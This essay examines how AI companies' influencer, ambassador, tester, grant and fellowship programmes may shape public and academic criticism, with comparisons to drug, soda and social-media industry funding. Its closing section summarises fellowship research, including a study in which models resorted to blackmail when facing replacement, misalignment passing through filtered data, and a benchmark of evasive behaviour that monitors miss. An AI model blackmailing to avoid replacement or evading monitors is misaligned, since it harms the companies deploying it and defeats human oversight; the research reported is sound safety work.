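AI companies also hire people who are already famous online. Microsoft has used Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers on Instagram and TikTok, to advertise its Copilot assistant. According to Fortune (2025), he filmed professional videos with the Copilot team in Los Angeles, asking Copilot about dating, travel and imposter syndrome. Microsoft put most of the videos on Copilot's TikTok account, which had only 176,000 followers. These videos are advertisements, and few viewers would mistake them for an independent assessment of Copilot.

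Ramp's *AI companies are using influencers to market like consumer brands* notes that about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, so a less obvious promoter, such as a programmer whose colleagues trust her reviews, may be worth more to them than a TikTok star. Contracts for paid promotion often forbid the promoter to disparage the sponsor. AI companies generally don't publish their contracts, so it is hard to know how common such clauses are in this industry.

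The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Under its endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, anyone who endorses a product should disclose any connection to the seller that the audience would not expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement. Such a "material connection" can be money, free products or early access, even if the seller asks for nothing in return. The company must tell its endorsers about the rule and take reasonable steps to check that they follow it.

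The guides include an example close to a campus ambassador. A young man joins a "street team" and earns points he can exchange for prizes each time he talks to friends about a company's products. The FTC expects him to tell his friends about this arrangement. An ambassador who recommends Claude over lunch is in much the same position. Anthropic encourages its community ambassadors to list the role on LinkedIn and GitHub, but the FTC advises disclosing the connection along with the endorsement, since people may never look at a profile.

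Compliance with disclosure rules seems poor. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty (2018) searched about 500,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest posts for affiliate links, which earn the poster a commission on sales. About a tenth of those with such links disclosed the arrangement. In a 2024 check of 576 influencers, the European Commission and national authorities found that 97% published commercial content but only a fifth consistently disclosed it. Neither study was about AI, and European law differs from American law. But students recruited for a year are unlikely to be more careful about advertising rules than people who make a living from promotion.

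One example of good disclosure is Simon Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog*. Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, began by stating that OpenAI had given him a free ticket and a seat in the "creator" area. In his first entry, published from that seat, he made a small criticism by mentioning that he had tried to build something with OpenAI's Codex that morning, had run into problems and had switched to a competing tool from Anthropic.

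The FTC's rule applies only to what people say in favour of a product. If a creator takes a company's money and then decides not to publish a bad review, she has made no endorsement to disclose. If everyone complied, the rule would help the public discount paid praise, but it would not reveal any criticism that the money had prevented.

### The Sora protest

In November 2024 a group of artists publicly turned against a programme of this kind. OpenAI had given about 300 artists free, unlimited use of Sora, its unreleased video generator. The group said OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, "red teamers" (people who look for a system's faults) and creative partners. A few artists, chosen through a competition, would also have their Sora films screened.

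On 26 November some of the artists put a tool on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone make videos with Sora through their access. OpenAI cut it off after about three hours, by which time the public had made 217 videos. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reprints the open letter that accompanied the tool. Seventeen artists and collectives signed the letter by name, and other testers signed anonymously.

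In their letter, the artists made three main complaints. Hundreds of artists were doing unpaid testing for a company worth $150 billion. OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. And the programme seemed to be less about "creative expression and critique" than about publicity, which they called "art washing". They did not object to AI as a tool for art, and added that if they had, "we probably wouldn't have been invited to this program".

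OpenAI paused access for all testers. A spokesperson told Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. The spokesperson also said that the artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to prioritize, and that OpenAI would keep supporting them with grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) adds that, according to OpenAI, artists only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details during development.

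These two accounts can both be true, because an artist could be free to ignore Sora and still need permission to show anyone what she had made with it. OpenAI's quoted replies did not address the approval rule, which is the complaint that matters most for criticism. If a tester found that Sora gave every surgeon a man's face, the clearest proof would be the videos, and under the rule the artists described, OpenAI could refuse to let her publish them. The company may have had a good reason for checking videos, such as preventing leaks of an unfinished product or stopping harmful material, but the same check would also have let it block criticism of the model.

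The protest was conduct criticism, and it depended on the programme, because outsiders had never been subject to the approval rule and could not have described it. According to Elwes, the protesters gave up their access and any place in future OpenAI schemes. The Forum later held two online events in early 2025 with other testers who were happier with the tool. At the second, called *Sora Alpha Artists*, Manuel Sainsily and William Selviz presented their latest methods for telling stories with AI. A company can reasonably invite people who like its product, and their views may have been more typical of the 300. But someone following the Forum would have heard from these two artists and from nobody who signed the letter.

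### How these roles compare with the paid medical speaker

| | Medical speaker | AI ambassador | Sora artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people listen | Professional standing | Friendship, or standing among local developers | Reputation as an artist |
| Reward | $500 to $2,500 or more for a talk | Credits and event money, or $3,600 a year | Free use of Sora; a chance of a screening |
| Control of content | Company slides, used unaltered | Company material on offer; the ambassador plans events | OpenAI's approval before sharing, according to the protesters |
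| Who bears the cost of bad advice | The patient | Mostly the person who takes the advice | Mostly other artists |
| Public record of rewards | A federal database | None | None |

Ambassadors are most like medical speakers in how companies use them. In both cases, companies rely on the credibility of people who already like the product, and give them training, material and an audience. Anthropic has postdocs who run workshops on Claude for fellow scientists, much as medical speakers talk to other doctors.

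The biggest difference is how easily the audience can check what it hears. A student who hears that Claude is good at statistics can try it that evening, whereas a patient can't tell whether her doctor chose a blood thinner because of a talk over lunch. This should make exaggerated claims about usefulness less harmful. It helps much less with claims about privacy, safety or the company's behaviour, which a student can't test this way.

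The law is also stricter with the medical speaker, but a doctor who has to keep to the company's slides can't say that a competing drug is better. Anthropic's published terms would allow an ambassador to tell developers that Claude is poor at some task and that they should use something else for it, though that doesn't mean many ambassadors do.

### Do these roles silence critics?

The companies say that the programmes spread useful skills and bring back complaints, and both claims have some merit. In summer 2025 Duke University held four workshops about AI tools. It usually considers 20 or 30 students a good turnout for a technology workshop, and these four drew between 700 and 800. Students clearly want the help, and Duke could provide it without student promoters, but a university with less money might welcome pizza and credits from a company. The feedback can be useful too, because an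 ambassador who has watched 40 beginners struggle with a product knows things about it that its engineers don't.

Ambassador and paid creator programmes mainly add favourable voices. They probably suppress little criticism from most of the people they recruit, because companies choose enthusiasts, few of whom would have investigated the company anyway. But the added voices can matter even if every critic carries on as before. Suppose a university committee is drafting rules on AI in coursework. It hears from two well-prepared student ambassadors, who have slides, a club of 60 members and an offer of free access. The students who dislike AI have no club or budget, and they are busy with exams that week. The committee may conclude that students are in favour, even though nobody has silenced those who object.

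The risk of silencing is greater for people who had something critical to say before the company approached them. They include the postdocs in Anthropic's science track, the experts in the OpenAI Forum and some of the Sora artists. A biologist who runs Claude workshops for a year may later review a paper on Claude's errors in biology or comment on it to a journalist. She is then both a promoter and an expert, and her audience may know about only one of these roles. The medical evidence suggests that promoting Claude would make her somewhat kinder to it, although nobody seems to have tested this on AI ambassadors.

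Private complaints have a less obvious drawback. If an ambassador notices that Claude invents references in Korean and reports it privately, Anthropic may fix the fault within a week, far sooner than it would have learned of it from a journal article, and users benefit. But if Anthropic decides that the fault isn't worth fixing, people who rely on Claude for Korean sources may never hear about it, because the ambassador has already reported it and may feel that her job is done.

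## How sponsors choose researchers and questions

AI companies recruit ambassadors who already like their products, and companies that fund research can similarly choose scientists whose methods tend to give results they like, or who study questions that don't threaten them. This can change the findings of a whole field even if no scientist feels grateful to a sponsor or nervous about upsetting it. Most of the evidence that this happens comes from medicine, food and social media. In AI, researchers have counted company-funded papers but have done much less to study how the funding affects their content.

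### The heart drug disaster

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. Arrhythmias set off most heart attacks, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) cites an estimate that the drugs had by then killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

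Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the theory, had been cautious about it. In 1979 he warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether those patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, which took days or weeks to measure, while measuring survival took years and cost far more.

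Drug companies looking for academic partners went to people like Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there argued that counting deaths would be "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed attended, but none gave a talk on the question.

The companies kept funding studies that used the quick measure. The researchers who ran these studies published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, and by the mid-1980s scientists without company funding were also using the quick measure.

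Morganroth's methods were the same before and after he began working with the companies, so their money doesn't seem to have changed his mind. Many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner call what happened industrial selection, in which a sponsor shifts a field's findings by funding researchers already inclined to favourable results, without changing what any of them does.

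After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Colleagues could see this, and some may have become more careful not to upset sponsors. The history alone can't rule that out, so Holman and Bruner also built a computer model in which money cannot influence anyone's judgement.

### How the model works

The model extends an earlier one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty simulated researchers try to work out whether a drug is better than no treatment. Patients do well 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it, so the drug is worse.

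1. In each round, every researcher tests the option she currently thinks is better. Some researchers can test 50 patients a round and others up to 100.
2. She then revises her beliefs using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She takes account of her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
3. Researchers define success differently. One researcher's methods might make the drug appear to work 52% of the time, and another's 41%.
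4. In each round there is a 2% chance that someone leaves the field. Her replacement copies the methods of one of the remaining researchers, and is more likely to copy someone who tests many patients.
5. A drug company pays for extra tests by every researcher whose methods flatter the drug by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points.

Suppose every researcher tests 75 patients a round and the company pays one of them to test another 100. Her colleagues then see more than twice as much evidence from her, and her chance of training the next newcomer rises from about 5% to about 11%.

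When all the simulated researchers used identical methods, industrial selection could not occur, because the company had nobody to favour. As their methods became more varied, the group more often settled on the worse option, even without a company. Company funding made this mistake more common, especially in larger amounts.

Holman and Bruner's most surprising result is that the group became less accurate when they added an independent funder, like America's National Science Foundation, that supported anyone who tested enough patients. For example, suppose two researchers can each test 60 patients unaided, and a public funder requires 75. If the company pays for 20 extra tests by the one whose methods favor the drug, she also qualifies for a public grant, and her stricter colleague gets nothing. The group did much better when the public funder ignored company-funded tests when deciding who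 qualified. In the real case, many of the heart researchers with company money also had grants from the National Institutes of Health.

A simulation like this shows that selection can mislead a field of honest people, but not how often it does. The simulated researchers also never ask whether a colleague's methods are biased, whereas real scientists argue about methods constantly. But the heart researchers argued about methods too, and it still took them about ten years to run the trial that settled the matter.

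### Ten labs and one sponsor

In a simpler, hypothetical example, ten labs each publish one paper a year on whether chatbots harm teenagers. Their methods differ, so their chances of finding harm are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. These add up to 5, so we should expect five of the ten papers to report harm.

A chatbot company now gives the first three labs enough money to triple their output. The field publishes 16 papers instead of 10, and the expected number that report harm rises from 5 to 6.4, but their share falls from 50% to 40%. No lab changed its methods, so every researcher can truthfully say that the money didn't affect her results. The company could also point out that there are more critical papers than before. A legislator who asks what most studies find would still get a more comforting answer.

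The effect can grow over time. The three sponsored labs now write nine of every 16 papers. Suppose the next generation of labs copies the methods of current labs in proportion to how many papers each lab writes, and the company again triples the output of labs whose chance of reporting harm is 0.3 or less. The share of papers that report harm then drops to about 31%.

A company would want to fund the same three labs whether its product was safe or dangerous, so its choice doesn't show which labs are right. Those three may have the best methods, and the others may be finding harm that isn't there, in which case the company has improved the research. Selection misleads the public only when the labs a sponsor favours are less accurate than the others, and outsiders often can't tell until someone runs a better study.

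AI research methods vary enough for sponsors to select among them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group of people, and a researcher can quickly check the result. Subtler biases in how the model describes the group often survive the training and are harder to detect. Effects on society are harder still to measure. A sponsor might favour the quick tests simply because they are cheap and finish before the grant runs out, much as heart researchers could measure arrhythmias in a fortnight.

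### Paying for a different question

A sponsor can also influence research without changing its findings, by funding work on different questions. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) examine companies that fund sound research on other causes of a harm, which draws attention away from their own product. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which supported research on exercise for years.

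In 2009, researchers were finding more health risks in sugary drinks, and Americans had begun to drink less soda. Rhona Applebaum, a Coca-Cola executive, thought that diet was getting too much attention and exercise too little, so she planned a programme to emphasise exercise, according to Carpenter in *How Coca-Cola's Calories-Out Myth Backfired Spectacularly*. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* reports that the company later spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group led by academics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, found that Coca-Cola chose the network's executives and drafted its mission statement. Coca-Cola had already given two of the founders $4 million in research funds.

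The network was a small part of the company's research funding. In *Coca-Cola*, Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) found 389 articles in 169 journals, published between 2008 and 2016, that acknowledged money from the company. Most of the support went to work on physical activity, and very little to the role of diet in obesity. In 2015 and 2016 Coca-Cola published lists of the researchers it funded, but these named only 42 of the articles' 907 authors. Some of the others may have been co-authors with no grant of their own, but for 152 of the articles, the lists named none of the authors.

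O'Connor and Freeborn use an example about sneezing to show how good studies can mislead even a perfectly rational reader. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you have a cold, and then you start to sneeze. In their example, the chance should rise to about 65%. If you then hear that the pollen count is high, you should lower it again, since pollen could explain the sneezing. Similarly, someone who reads ten good studies showing that inactivity makes people fat has reason to blame soda a bit less. Each study may be correct, but the reader will blame soda too little if nobody has paid for ten equally good studies of soda.

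According to Serôdio and colleagues, the main message of Coca-Cola's network was that there was no compelling evidence of a significant link between sugary drinks and obesity, a message that went beyond distraction and was closer to denial. A later team used freedom of information laws to obtain five of the company's research agreements with universities. Popular Science's *Coca-Cola funds health research—and can kill the studies it doesn't like* quotes the lead researcher, Sarah Steele, as saying that the agreements gave Coca-Cola influence over studies "at various stages".

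A cleaner example comes from the mid-twentieth century, when the sugar industry funded research on dietary fat and heart disease while egg and dairy groups funded research on sugar and heart disease. O'Connor and Freeborn cite historians who found little evidence that the sugar industry's money directly affected the nutrition research it paid for. The rival sponsors may also have partly offset each other. Rival AI companies could offset each other in the same way on whose chatbot gives worse medical advice, but not on limits to the whole industry.

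O'Connor and Freeborn think this kind of research tends to do harm when a company funds and publicises it cynically. Motive matters for deciding whom to blame, but a reader who sees ten studies of inactivity and none of soda will reach the same conclusion whether the sponsor was cynical or sincerely interested in exercise.

### What happened in social media research

Social media companies offer a closer comparison with AI, because outsiders depend on them for data and several of them also build AI models. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for what they call disclosable ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X, meaning funding, employment or collaboration recent enough that a journal's rules would require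 authors to declare it. The rules cover the past three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

The study found disclosable ties to the industry for 49% of the 295 papers, but a reader could have identified a link from the paper alone in only 20%. An explicit statement that the authors had no competing interests appeared in 227 papers, yet 42% of those had disclosable ties.

Only 21% of authors had ties to a company, most often Meta. The team measured how long companies had supported each author in company-years, counting each company separately, so three years with Meta and three with Google would be six company-years. The top tenth of authors held 79% of the total, and one had 33 company-years. Authors with at least three papers in these journals were likely to have a tie, and nearly all of those with six or more did. Papers with ties got roughly twice as much attention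 as the others, including citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents.

Journals often ask prominent scientists to judge other people's work, so the team also looked at editors and reviewers. It identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers. About a third of these editors had a tie, and they handled about a third of the papers. None of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie. Of the papers that editors with ties handled, 11% were by the editor's recent coauthors. The team found no editor without ties who had handled a recent coauthor's paper.

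Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 82 had let the journals name them, and about 30% of those had recent ties. From this the team estimated that 80% of all the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is much less certain than the 49% figure, because the team assumed that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who were named.

However, the search of public records probably missed a lot of company funding. For the editors, the team could also check CVs, which list grants that companies never announced. This check showed that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

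Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the papers into five topics, based on the earlier work they cited. The share of papers with industry ties was close to the overall average for mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. It was above average for the sharing of misinformation, where many papers describe experiments on why people pass on false headlines. It was below average for what the team calls platform dynamics, the topic most likely to reveal harm from the platforms themselves.

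There were nearly twice as many papers on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics, but they received about half as many citations each from other scientists. The two topics therefore had similar citation totals, while misinformation sharing got considerably more public attention. If company funding is the reason there are so many misinformation papers, it has helped draw more public attention to users' mistakes than to the platforms' design.

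### What the social media study leaves open

Companies could produce this pattern by distracting researchers from their products, but there are other possible explanations. Meta may have persuaded scientists to study misinformation, or picked scientists who were already studying it. Or public alarm about false news may have drawn both the companies and the scientists to the subject. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies changed anyone's priorities. They also can't tell whether ties to companies make scientists prominent or companies seek out scientists who are already prominent.

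The mental health result doesn't fit the distraction theory well. Companies have a lot to lose if research shows that their products harm teenagers, so they would have good reason to steer scientists away from the subject or flood it with friendly work, but the share of mental health papers with ties was unremarkable. However, the study compared topics and didn't check whether scientists with ties reached kinder conclusions within each one. Papers on either misinformation or mental health can be reassuring or very damaging to Facebook.

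The seriousness of many of the ties is also debatable. The most common kind was collaboration, which means having written a paper with a company's employee. A sociologist who wrote one paper with a former student now at Google would count towards the 49% just as much as one whom Meta had funded for ten years. If we counted only funding and employment, the share would probably be noticeably lower. But working with an employee can be more valuable than a grant if it is the only way to get the company's data, and a scientist who hopes to do it again has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The concentration of support is therefore more worrying than the 49% figure, because a person with 33 company-years clearly has ties that go beyond a single paper with a former student.

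Outsiders can't easily count the ties again under a stricter definition, because the team did not release its data, saying it could not anonymise the scientists in it. The team declared that West was listed on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money, and that the university centre to which he and another author belong has taken funding from Microsoft.

### How much AI research companies pay for

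*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) uses the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify who funded them. Companies funded 4% of the papers in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Over the last five years of the data, they funded about 10%, while governments and non-profits funded about 51%.

The company-funded papers were more influential than these shares suggest. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with company funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The company-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than expected. This fits the part of Holman and Bruner's model in which productive researchers shape what everyone else believes. But companies may have picked better researchers, or given them enough computing power to do work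 that others found useful. We also can't tell from a highly cited paper on image recognition whether its authors would criticise Google.

The data end in 2022, so they miss almost everything since ChatGPT's release. They also leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database the team used did not cover it.

Older counts of researchers' ties gave much higher figures. In 2020 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared big technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. Casper and colleagues report that the Abdallas found a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money or an award from one. Gnewuch and colleagues mention another earlier finding, closer to the subject of criticism, that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in leading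 journals had at least one author with financial ties to such companies.

These figures are consistent with the 10%. A professor who took a Google award in 2012 would count as having a tie for the rest of her career, but few of her later papers would list Google as a funder. The professors' count is now mainly of historical interest, since it came before the boom in commercial AI and before OpenAI and Anthropic became major sponsors.

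Casper and colleagues also give an example of undisclosed ties in AI policy. A 2024 article by 17 researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they commit to far-reaching rules. Five of the 17 had positions at for-profit companies, including Meta, that the article didn't mention. A note added later said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Casper and his co-authors disagree with the article's position, so they had a motive to look for such ties, but readers on either side could have used the information.

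These counts measure how common company money is and how much attention the papers get. Learning whether sponsors are selecting or distracting AI researchers would require comparing what funded and unfunded researchers study and conclude, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues began to do for social media. Until someone makes that comparison for AI, the best available evidence is what companies offer to fund.

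### Anthropic's $200 million fund

In June 2026 Anthropic promised $200 million for outside research on AI and the economy, as reported in ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The following month it explained what it wanted to fund. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) has five priorities:

- how employers introduce AI, and whether workers have a say in it
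- retraining, apprenticeships and help with finding a new job
- income support for people who lose their jobs to AI
- ways to give workers a share of the gains, such as investment accounts or dividends
- public spending, including guaranteed jobs and help for badly affected towns

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for roughly seven to 40 of them. It will make no direct grant below $1 million. Anthropic's earlier awards were $10,000 to $50,000, which economists and doctoral students could use for a six-month project. The company says it struggled to manage many small grants and expects large ones to achieve more.

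The agenda invites research that could work against Anthropic's interests, including studies of public ownership stakes and of taxes on AI companies' profits and computing power. If a trial showed that a tax on computing power paid for a popular dividend, governments might adopt the tax, and Anthropic would have to pay it. The agenda also criticizes existing evidence on AI at work as short-term and calls for longer studies of education and income support. A sponsor that wanted an economic equivalent of the quick arrhythmia test would be unlikely to request longer studies.

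But all five priorities, like most of the questions for Anthropic's earlier economic grants, are about how everyone else should adapt to AI. None covers how quickly companies should release new models, whether they should pause, or how they lobby the governments that would have to pay for retraining. If AI causes mass unemployment, both a lack of good retraining and the speed of these releases will have contributed to the suffering, but the fund will produce a lot of evidence about retraining and little about release speed.

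Anthropic's preference for large randomised trials and ambitious pilots also favours questions about policies such as cash payments over questions about slowing AI development. A researcher can give 500 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, which would cost $18 million, well within the fund's range. Someone who wants to study what would happen if AI companies slowed down can't randomly assign people to that outcome, so she has to use history, theory or comparisons between countries, and is unlikely to need $5 million.

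Anthropic welcomes proposals outside its five priorities, so an economist could apply for funding to study whether AI companies have too much market power. But it says it is more likely to fund projects that fit those priorities, so a team about to spend three months on an application will probably choose a topic that does.

### Who can't apply

Universities, research institutes and policy research organisations can apply, as can non-profits that have run large field experiments. Individuals can lead a project for their institution but can't apply on their own behalf. Some small projects may still get money indirectly, because Anthropic is interested in partners that could run a programme of small pilots.

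The $1 million minimum probably matters more for criticism than the rules on who may apply. Model criticism and trials of economic policy can be expensive, but conduct and policy criticism are often cheap. A historian might need $60,000 to spend a year comparing what AI companies told legislators in private with what they said in public. The fund would exclude her project for falling below the minimum, even if nobody at Anthropic disliked her work.

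Large grants also concentrate support on few recipients, as happened in social media research. At $100,000 per person a year, a centre with a $20 million grant could employ 40 researchers for five years. Some of them would go on to train students, edit journals and advise governments. If Anthropic chose the centre because it runs excellent trials, the field would gain more people who can run them. It would also gain more people who think of AI policy as designing good programmes for workers, and a smaller share would think of it as controlling companies.

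### Would anyone else pay?

The political scientist Henry Farrell made the main objection to this kind of funding in a New York Times article with Alison Gopnik and James Evans. They wrote that the AI companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". Farrell (2026) goes further in *How should social science think about AI?*, where he suspects that senior people at some of the companies know how unpopular AI is in America and want social scientists to help make it easier to accept. He gives no direct evidence. The article's claim doesn't depend on this suspicion, since a company can sincerely want to help displaced workers and still have little interest in research on whether to displace them.

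Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher who co-wrote both the paper on industrial distraction and the study of social media research, has also written about the fund. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money* (2026), she asks what the "funding-starved social sciences" will lose by accepting its money. Her paper with Freeborn had already called for policies that separate industry from science more strictly.

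The shortage of funding is also the best argument for taking the money. According to Farrell, the Trump administration is ending the National Science Foundation's support for political science, economics and sociology. An $18 million trial of income support was always hard to fund, and without Anthropic there may be no trial. A government choosing between guaranteed jobs and cash payments in 2030 would be better off with a trial funded by an AI company than with none. Sponsors also have less room to influence the results of randomised trials than those of many other kinds of research, although sponsored drug trials show that they still have some.

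Farrell and his co-authors want public funding to replace the companies' funding. That would be better for independence, but it doesn't help a researcher who has to pay her staff next year.

The cuts do make selection more powerful, though, because the same grants have a bigger effect on a field's overall findings when there is less other money. In the example of the ten labs, the company's grants reduced the share of papers that found harm from 50% to 40%. If cuts in public funding also halved the output of the other seven labs, the share would fall to 34%. Anthropic didn't cause the cuts, and its grants might do a lot of good.

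### How other companies' grants compare

Other companies restrict the questions differently. OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers address a subject on which its own product might be doing harm, and Anthropic's five priorities mostly avoid such subjects. These grants are at most $1 million, the minimum that Anthropic's fund will grant directly, so they are small enough for a single lab. OpenAI's exchange for economists makes even smaller grants and provides usage data, which may mainly attract people whose questions require it.

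Microsoft's fellowships give researchers the least choice of what to study, because Microsoft sets the challenge. That makes sense for a programme meant to produce useful technology, but such a programme is unlikely to produce much criticism of Microsoft.

Google.org gave part of its $15 million to think tanks, which write for legislators, so this money bears more directly on policy criticism than most university grants do. A think tank that has always favoured light regulation could use Google's money to publish more reports without changing its position. Nobody seems to have checked whether Google, or any other AI company, chose such organisations over similar ones whose views suited it less.

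Selection can also happen without a grant programme. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, argues that depending on wealth from Anthropic would weaken AI safety groups' ability to say that the company "should be constrained", even if it is behaving well. Although the essay includes no measurements, the effect is plausible, and nobody would have to intend it. An Anthropic employee does nothing wrong by donating to the safety groups she finds most sensible, but those are unlikely to include groups that want to shut down her employer.

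## Fellowships and the route to a job

A fellow usually depends on her sponsor more than a grant-holder does. An economist with a grant from Anthropic keeps her existing job and colleagues. A fellow works full time on a project with a mentor from the company, and may hope that the company will hire her when the fellowship ends. That hope could discourage some kinds of criticism and encourage others.

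### From application to paper

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 and planned 10 to 15 six-month places, mainly for experienced technical people who wanted to move into AI safety research. By mid-2026 more than 200 people had taken part, according to Anthropic, and the fellowships lasted four months. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, while other selective full-time programmes accept 3% to 10%.

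Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, manages the applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellowship. Candidates go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. Constellation also provides desks for fellows in OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, answers its applicants' questions, and has its own fellowship. A researcher who annoys someone at Constellation may therefore have fewer places left to apply.

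Anthropic's mentors then "pitch" project ideas to the new fellows, who choose one and develop it with the mentor. The project has to fit Anthropic's research priorities. Fellows therefore have a choice, but only among ideas that company staff proposed. A fellow who wanted to study Anthropic's lobbying would have to find a mentor willing to supervise that, and the listed research areas are all technical. OpenAI also names priority areas, including ethics and serious misuse, and says that fellows will work closely with its mentors, but it doesn't say in its announcement who proposes the projects.

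Both companies want fellows to publish. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to be first or joint first author of a paper. Neither company explains in its public notices who approves a paper or what happens if a fellow and her mentor disagree about it. But mentors are often co-authors, and journals normally expect every author to agree to a submission, so a mentor could hold up a paper without a formal right to veto it.

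If an Anthropic employee suggested the topic of a fellow's paper and helped write it, then Anthropic had some control over both. The paper isn't fully independent criticism, even if it shows a serious fault in Claude, though the public still learns about the fault.

### Pay and access

Anthropic paid its first fellows $2,100 a week and budgeted about $10,000 a month per fellow for computing and other research costs, according to a fuller version of its announcement. For the groups starting in May and July 2026, it raised the stipend to $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, with roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The new stipend is about twice what Constellation pays on its own Astra Fellowship and three times the stipend at MATS, a large safety research programme that no AI company runs, although MATS also helps with housing.

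| Programme | Length | Pay per month | Research or computing budget per month | Access to the company's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows, 2025 | 6 months | About $9,100 | About $10,000 | Public models only |
| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 | 4 months | About $16,700 | About $15,000 | Mostly public models |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Amount not in the announcement | Credits; amount not in the announcement | No internal systems |
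| Astra (Constellation) | 5 months | $8,400 | About $15,000 | Not a company programme |
| MATS | 12 weeks | About $5,400 | About $8,700 | Not a company programme |

The companies are more generous with money than with access, and most fellows can test models only about as much as a paying customer could. Anthropic's first fellows could use only models that anyone could download or pay to query, and the 2026 groups were to rely mainly on such models. OpenAI's fellows get credits but cannot use its internal systems. Fellows do talk to company staff, and Anthropic's first group had weekly research meetings and a shared Slack channel.

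A foundation or government could therefore pay for much of the same research without involving the company. The usage-data pilot was an exception because only Anthropic had the records.

Google and its DeepMind unit place students and fellows on research teams for several months, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Some of them work on safety, though safety isn't always the programme's stated purpose.

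### What fellows publish

Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from their fellowship. In its notice for the mid-2026 groups, the company said over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. The second figure may also count unpublished papers, since publication can take months.

The table below classifies ten projects. Anthropic names nine of them as fellows' work, and Anna Soligo describes the tenth as part of her fellowship. The table leaves out TASTE, which Anthropic lists without a description.

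| Project | What the fellows did | Kind of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment | Put 16 models in simulated companies, where some resorted to blackmail | Model, including Anthropic's |
| Subliminal learning | Showed that models can pass on bad traits through data that looks harmless | Model, about a training method |
| SLEIGHT-Bench | Collected evasive behaviour that AI monitors fail to catch | Model |
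| Smart-contract attacks | Built agents that found $4.6 million of exploitable flaws in blockchain programs | Model, about a dangerous ability |
| Gemma study | Examined how a Google model reacts when users keep telling it that it is wrong | Model, a rival's |
| Petri | Built a tool for auditing models | None |
| Model spec midtraining | Taught models the content of the document describing their intended behaviour | None |
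| Open-source circuits | Released a tool that partly traces how a model reaches an answer | None |
| Rapid response | Blocked whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a handful of attacks | None |
| Persona vectors | Developed a way to track character traits inside a model | None |

Half of the ten are criticism of models, some of it serious. In the agentic misalignment study, models from several developers could send emails and read sensitive information without supervision, and they behaved harmfully when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with those of the company deploying them. In the subliminal learning study, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference. Misalignment spread the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student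 had the same base model. This risk is not specific to Claude, because training one model on another's output is common across the industry.

Two of the tools may also lead to more criticism by other people. Anyone can use Petri to test Claude, or the circuits software to study compatible models, without asking Anthropic.

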